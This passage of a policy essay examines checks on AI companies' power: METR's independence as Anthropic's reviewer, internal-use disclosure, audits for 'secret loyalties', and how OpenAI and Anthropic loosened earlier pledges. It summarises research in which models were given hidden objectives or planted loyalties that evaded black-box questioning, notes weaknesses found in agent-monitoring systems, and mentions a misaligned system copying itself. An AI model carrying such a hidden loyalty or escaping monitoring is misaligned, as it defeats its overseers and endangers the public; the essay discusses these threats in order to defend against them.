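| Gujarat's new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | State rules | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, broadly | METR, after limited redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | OpenAI, by agreement | The assessors, within varying limits |
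| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The auditor reports to the board |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | The EU budget | The AI Act | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Taxpayers | Agreement with the developer | The institute, within that agreement |

### The dispute over METR

In a post quoted by Townhall, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR is independent when it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The links to staff are easy to document. METR grew out of a research centre run by Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's team includes former employees of all three leading companies.

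Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and, above all, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

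METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. It does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not seem to need fees from AI companies.

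METR has also tightened its rules. In an earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from company employees other than senior decision makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She said then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR's links to Anthropic's investors are harder to assess. A widely read post by Kevin Bass claims that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose Anthropic stake could be worth over $7 billion. Protos has not verified the claim, and its article *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz's reply that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. A plainer link is that METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter, and the fund's main donor,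 Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares rise, such donors have more to give, even if nobody at Anthropic pays METR. But they give because they fear AI, so they would hardly welcome a lenient review of a dangerous model.

METR's defenders can say that people with the necessary expertise tend to have the ties. Barnes argues that assessing a developer's safety claims takes people who might otherwise work for a developer. METR also has a record of looking for problems. In March 2026 one of its staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research found more in OpenAI's. But a company has good reason to welcome a list of weaknesses it can fix, so we can't infer from these findings what METR would do with one that the company wanted to hide.

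In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits some deference to companies. It says that its work relies on strong relationships with them, that this influenced its decision to let them leave the pilot silently, and that it contested relatively few redactions. The admission counts against METR's independence, but making it went against METR's interests, which is a reason to trust its other disclosures.

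The Gujarat results suggest that both sides focus too much on who works at METR. Auditors there told the truth far more often once the plants could not choose or pay them. METR takes no company money, but Anthropic chose it and could end its access, and nobody is assigned to repeat its work. A government could assign METR, Apollo or another qualified group to each company at random, and have a second group redo part of every review. Few groups are qualified, so a company might often get the one it would have chosen, but it could not replace that group after an unfavorable report.

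Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges's objection about authority is strongest here, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Even with that protection, examiners may still be too lenient. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks, and he found that its staff were too deferential to them.

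METR's outlook may matter more than its funding when it reviews judgments about concentrated power. Its stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. People who devote their careers to that problem may agree with Anthropic that a careful company should stay ahead of its competitors, even if no gift or friendship influences them. They would then be likely to miss a company using the risk of misalignment to justify too much power, even though they were well placed to find misalignment itself.

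### What the reviewers examine

In the earlier comparison of one AI project with several, the controllers misjudged both the chance that they would abuse their power and the chance of a catastrophe with several projects. A review of their own model would check only the 6% chance of a catastrophe with one project, which they had estimated correctly. Reviewers inside every company could together improve the estimate of catastrophe risk with several projects, but they would still not examine the chance of abuse.

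Most existing reviews and proposals don't cover the risk that AI companies seize power. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers. His list omits seizure of power by AI companies, although he had named that danger in January. OpenAI's four assessments all concern its models and its safeguards against them. METR's remit at Anthropic also includes the company's practices. If Anthropic adopted Amodei's suggestion that no individual should use large amounts of computing power without accountability, METR could check whether the company kept to it.

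Laws on internal use address the problem more directly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. Employees often have access to stronger models than the public does, sometimes without the usual safety filters. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos for at least six weeks before the company announced it. But the laws set no minimum standard for the developer's plan.

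Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report that would state how many people have each level of access, how the company logs and monitors them, and how much more they could do with an internal model than with a public one. Anyone worried about exclusive access would want these facts. But the proposal is aimed at employees and contractors who misuse their access, perhaps for a foreign government or a criminal group. A chief executive who authorises his own unmonitored use may break no rule, in which case his use would not appear among the violations. This part of the report would also go to regulators in confidence, because a public version could help a malicious insider. That is reasonable, but everyone else would have to rely on the regulator.

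Reviewers could also ask who makes a company's decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an Apollo Research report, proposes that companies disclose how far they have handed over research, review and decisions to AI agents. Companies currently disclose this voluntarily, each using its own measures. The report focuses on loss of control, but the same disclosures could show which people still have to approve a major step. If 50 employees had to agree to a deployment last year and three executives can order one now, power has become more concentrated even if every agent is aligned.

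Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time in August 2026. Its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. No team could read every transcript, so six METR researchers have to sample. A review of leaders' power would need its own sample, drawn from the requests that executives and their staff make to the models.

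None of these arrangements explicitly includes a review of the leadership's strategic reasoning, where self-serving bias would do the most harm. A reviewer could compare the company's past forecasts of its rivals' progress with what happened, or ask whether its argument for staying ahead would also justify a rival in trying to do so. Pistillo and colleagues note that frontier companies expect an early advantage to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". A reviewer could ask what the board has decided to do with such a lead, and who could stop the board from doing it.

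METR already sees confidential material and publishes conclusions drawn from it. A strategy reviewer could do the same, though companies will object that competitors would want to read these papers. The exemption for legally privileged material is a bigger obstacle, since a company could bring its lawyers into every sensitive discussion. Expertise in testing models also doesn't qualify someone to judge a plan for dominating an industry. Competition lawyers, historians and former intelligence analysts might do better.

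### Reviewers with interests of their own

Governments can send in reviewers whom no company can dismiss, but governments have interests too, which can affect what they disclose. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. In 1965 it decided not to publish an updated study of severe reactor accidents, which had found worse consequences than a study it published in 1957. It released the papers only in 1973.

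Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the safety regulator.

Several bodies that review AI have a similar double role. The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models and also helps to promote European AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government department responsible for the growth of the technology industry. In February 2025, the government gave the institute its present name and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Pistillo and colleagues want the disclosure standard to come from a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose name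 includes both tasks. An agency like this may examine a company's misconduct well, but it is less likely to ask whether its own government should have an unrestricted model.

Foreign institutes have less reason to protect an American president or chief executive. British officials, for example, gain nothing if a few Americans escape the checks on their power. But they need access to American models, which the US government has already restricted once, and that gives them a reason to soften their criticism. The US government is also unlikely to let a foreign institute inspect a military project, where the danger of an AI-enabled coup may be greatest.

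Legislatures can summon witnesses and withhold money. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack. But legislators can become attached to an industry too. The congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission was one of nuclear power's strongest champions until Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Opposition members have the best motive to look for abuses, but they often lack the votes to open an inquiry. Germany's constitution lets a quarter of the members of parliament force an inquiry, so a majority cannot block one into its own ministers.

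Courts have already uncovered more about AI leaders' reasoning than any evaluator has. Musk's lawsuit made public many of the OpenAI founders' emails, which no company would have volunteered. Judges can compel evidence and cannot easily be dismissed for an unwelcome ruling. But they have to wait for someone to sue, and the founders' emails were years old by the time the public read them. Judges also decide only the legal question before them.

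Every reviewer has some stake, so a panel can try to balance competing interests. An AI company, a rival, the legislature's opposition and a foreign institute could each nominate a member. If the company's nominee underestimates the company's chance of abusing power by four percentage points and the rival's nominee overestimates it by three, the average of their estimates is only half a percentage point too low. Averaging would not remove an assumption the members share, such as that some company has to win the AI race.

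Nominees may also feel that they represent whoever chose them. In an experiment Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev published in 2017, professional arbitrators tended to favour the side they believed had appointed them. An independent office could reduce the problem by drawing the members from each side's list without telling them who nominated them. The members should then write down their estimates before they meet, and publish them separately if they still disagree afterwards.

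## Rules that limit power whatever its holder believes

Even a balanced panel can misjudge the danger, and people in power can ignore its judgment. Another approach is to accept that some leaders will trust themselves too much and to limit the harm they can do. For example, a rule that two people must approve any unmonitored use of a model protects everyone else whether or not the chief executive judges himself accurately.

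In the earlier example, controllers who slightly underrated their own danger chose a single AI project, with a total risk of 16%, over several projects with a total of 13%. Suppose safeguards halved the chance of a seizure of power in both cases. The totals would become 6% + 5% = 11% for one project and 11% + 1% = 12% for several. The disinterested judge would now choose the single project too, so the controllers' bias would no longer lead to the wrong choice. But the controllers also help decide whether to adopt the safeguards. If they put the chance of their own abuse at 4%, they will expect the safeguards to cut the risk by two percentage points instead of five, and may decide that the safeguards aren't worth adopting.

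### Rules for the models and the people who run them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought propose rules for both developers and governments. Developers already train their models to follow a document, often called a model spec, that describes how the models should behave. The spec should require a model to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, get around the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Obeying the law isn't enough because inserting a secret loyalty may be legal.

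Executives could escape these rules by using a version of the model without safeguards. Developers already make such versions. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that "helpful only" versions of Claude Mythos existed alongside the standard one during training. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that developers avoid making them, or make them only for particular tests and then delete them. If a developer keeps one, several people should have to approve access, and the developer should log all use. A leader might first consider a coup after reading an unrestricted model's output that seizing power was the best way to achieve his aims, so restricting access could stop some plots before they begin.

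A single request to a model may look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and someone looking for a software flaw may be trying to fix it. Developers should also look for patterns across many sessions, taking the user's job into account. This helps only if a plotter needs many answers from the model, and in a military system one harmful response might be enough.

Company policies are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop. Davidson and colleagues see particular promise in contracts between developers and governments, because neither side can change the terms alone. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a contract doesn't restrain a government that can punish the other party for enforcing it. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could label the company a supply-chain risk for insisting on them.

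### Audits for secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model would appear to follow the rules, so auditors would have to look for the hidden loyalty. Developers would need to give them access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Davidson and his co-authors cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not.

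Two papers presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, study these loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model rarely exposed a loyalty they had planted, and that checking its training data was more useful. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, urge technical researchers to prioritize the problem. They think public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation might deal with a loyalty the developer admits to, but not with one designed to stay hidden.

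Auditors who find that a model favours someone may still be unable to tell whether anybody intended it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how, in July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk runs, said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

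A plotter would also face technical problems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a model might not learn the loyalty its trainer intended, or might apply it in the wrong situations. Such mistakes might deter a careful plotter and give auditors strange behaviour to investigate. But in an army, even a loyalty that worked only some of the time could be disastrous.

Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert into a model. Different teams could write the model spec, prepare the training data and train the model, so that nobody controlled every stage. At least two people could review all the code. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, and it already requires those that have signed it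 to protect against insider threats, according to Delaney and colleagues. Chief executives are insiders, so these protections should apply to them too, and they should not be able to exempt themselves.

### Access, suppliers and government use

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful AI systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access, but how widely developers should share a system depends on what it can do.

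- **Strategic planning:** The public should usually have access. If that is too dangerous, employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it. An opposition party could then use equally good advice to spot a president's legal manoeuvres.
- **AI research:** Employees and auditors should have access so that nobody can create secret loyalties they are unable to detect.
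- **Hacking:** People who protect critical systems should get access first and share it more widely once they have repaired the most important flaws. Several people should watch them, in case someone exploits a flaw instead of repairing it.
- **Weapons development:** Few people should have access, but both the executive and the legislature should supervise the work.

Anthropic arranged a head start for defenders with Mythos. The proposal on hacking goes further. Within an AI company, it would also exclude executives and the staff who do the final stages of training from the early defenders, because they are well placed to insert a secret loyalty into a model.

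Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, so that a plotter who corrupted one supplier's systems would not control the whole force. The suppliers also need to use AI from different developers, because buying drones from four companies gives little protection if all four use the same developer's model. Even separate suppliers might not be enough. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so the uncorrupted systems would have to be able to resist and actually do so. Davidson and his co-authors also want autonomous weapons to have a human-controlled off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

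Governments should use AI only for legitimate state functions, never for a party's advantage, and nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Alternatively, orders to a large group could require approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones. A more speculative rule would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so that putting down an uprising would require human soldiers, who can refuse. The executive would have to follow these principles, but legislatures and courts should be able to enforce them, so that they bind even a president who wants to waive them.

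### What became of OpenAI's limits

AI companies have already limited their own power in some ways. In its filings from 2016 to 2019, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). In its 2018 charter, it pledged to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it kept its nonprofit in control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors.

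By 2024 OpenAI planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control. In *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), a coalition that included former OpenAI employees asked why the safeguards Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the board made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

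OpenAI still dropped the profit cap, explaining that it had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many AGI companies. Anthropic, xAI and others had indeed joined the race. But competition also makes investors less likely to earn enough to reach a cap, so it might have made the cap unnecessary without requiring OpenAI to remove it.

The need for money explains that better. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual structure. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Even an unbiased leader might have given in to that pressure. Bias could have come in earlier, when OpenAI's founders judged that their mission required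 them to lead. According to its 2018 charter, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Anyone who accepts this can treat every limit that slows fundraising as a threat to the mission.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the company (Fortune, 2025), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair Taylor (2025) writes that the foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. This gives the foundation a financial reason not to slow the company down. It also had such a reason before the restructuring, because profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit.

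The nonprofit's control survived because OpenAI had given outsiders the power to defend it. A charity answers to state attorneys general, who can object if it gives up assets or control it holds for a public purpose. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists their oversight and the charter's promise to stop and assist among the remaining safeguards, but not nonprofit governance of AGI once OpenAI has developed it.

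In April, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". His principles do not repeat the old charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether that promise stands. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before proceeding. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman offers people access to AI but does not mention a choice of competing providers. OpenAI could therefore dominate the industry and still claim to have kept its word. Altman also reserves the right to change the principles if OpenAI explains when, how and why.

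### What became of Anthropic's limits

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake some control over the company. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and can choose a majority of its directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A new version of the company's safety policy, in force since February 2026, gives the trust another role. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic may decide to proceed partly because its model adds little to the danger that competitors already create. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. An outside check is valuable here because self-serving bias is likely to distort the company's comparison of itself with its rivals. If the trust refused to approve such a report and Anthropic complied,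 that would be good evidence that the trust can restrain the company.

The same revision removed Anthropic's best-known limit, a pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original 2023 pledge made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic makes weaker promises about future models and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

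Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had become hard to tell when a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could not claim they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

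Only some of the facts had changed. Anthropic writes that it already expected in 2023 that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would help by then. Unclear thresholds are a better reason to improve the tests than to give up the pause. Competition therefore seems to be the main explanation, as Anthropic says.

Bias could still have affected how Anthropic weighed the competition. It argues that less responsible developers might take the lead if it fell behind, which assumes that Anthropic is more responsible than they are. OpenAI or xAI could say the same of Anthropic. But two outsiders who examined the argument, Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first and then came to agree with most of Anthropic's reasons. They add that the old pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model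 had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. They also say that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, says that Anthropic could always change the policy, but admits that people could easily get the impression it was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Both may be right. A promise that the company can revise leaves the decision to the people whose judgment it was meant to restrain, and they make that decision after the promise has become hard to keep.

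The pledge concerned dangerous models and would not have stopped a chief executive from abusing a safe one. A goal in the new policy comes closer to addressing that kind of abuse. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development and plans to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It calls this a public goal, not a hard commitment, and its announcement leaves open whether the records will cover what senior executives ask of the models.

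### The cost of sharing and dividing power

Whenever a developer shares a dangerous model, it creates another chance for someone to misuse or steal it. In an invented example, a developer's leaders have a 10% chance of abusing a model that only they can use. Each additional body with access has an even chance of exposing and stopping the abuse. But every body with access, including the developer, adds a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic leak or misuse. If we add the risks as before, the total for *n* bodies is

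10% × 0.5^(*n* − 1) + 0.5% × *n*.

| Bodies with access | Abuse by the leaders | Leak or misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

Sharing access with a few other bodies removes most of the danger, but sharing it with 19 is almost as bad as sharing it with none. If the model is easier to steal or misuse, so that each body adds 2%, the best number falls to three. Leaders who put the chance of their own abuse at 4% instead of 10% would still do best to give two or three other bodies access, so they could be badly biased and still reach a sensible decision. But the example assumes that the bodies act independently, and five agencies that all answer to the same president might protect the public no better than one.

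Buying from several suppliers has few drawbacks if several good ones already exist. Keeping extra developers at the frontier to divide power has more, because they might race each other and each would have models to protect from theft. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and have better security. Dividing power this way therefore raises the same misalignment and misuse risks that make a single project attractive.

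Dividing authority can also delay a response to a misaligned system, such as one that is copying itself to other computers. One authorised person should therefore be able to stop a system, while several should have to agree before anyone restarts it or removes its safeguards. This will lead to some needless stops. If each of five people has a 5% chance of stopping the system needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless stop is about 23%. That is acceptable for most systems, because a temporary stop gives nobody more power. But shutting down a military system should require more than one person's agreement, since one mistaken or bribed officer could otherwise leave the country undefended.

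Logging does not give dangerous abilities to anyone new or delay a shutdown. It takes some work, and the logs would need protection from thieves. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a court could order a company to hand over its logs as evidence. That would hurt the company but may benefit everyone else, as the release of the OpenAI founders' emails did.

Whistleblower protection carries little misuse risk if employees have a secure way to report abuses without publishing dangerous details. It will become less useful as AI replaces the employees who might speak up. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, though a system secretly loyal to that person presumably would not.

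Requiring several people to approve rare steps, such as opening a model without safeguards, also does little harm, because a delay of a few hours seldom matters. The requirement offers little protection if the person asking can dismiss the approvers. A chief executive may have a good reason not to share a hacking model with outsiders, but he would find it much harder to justify refusing a log of his own use.
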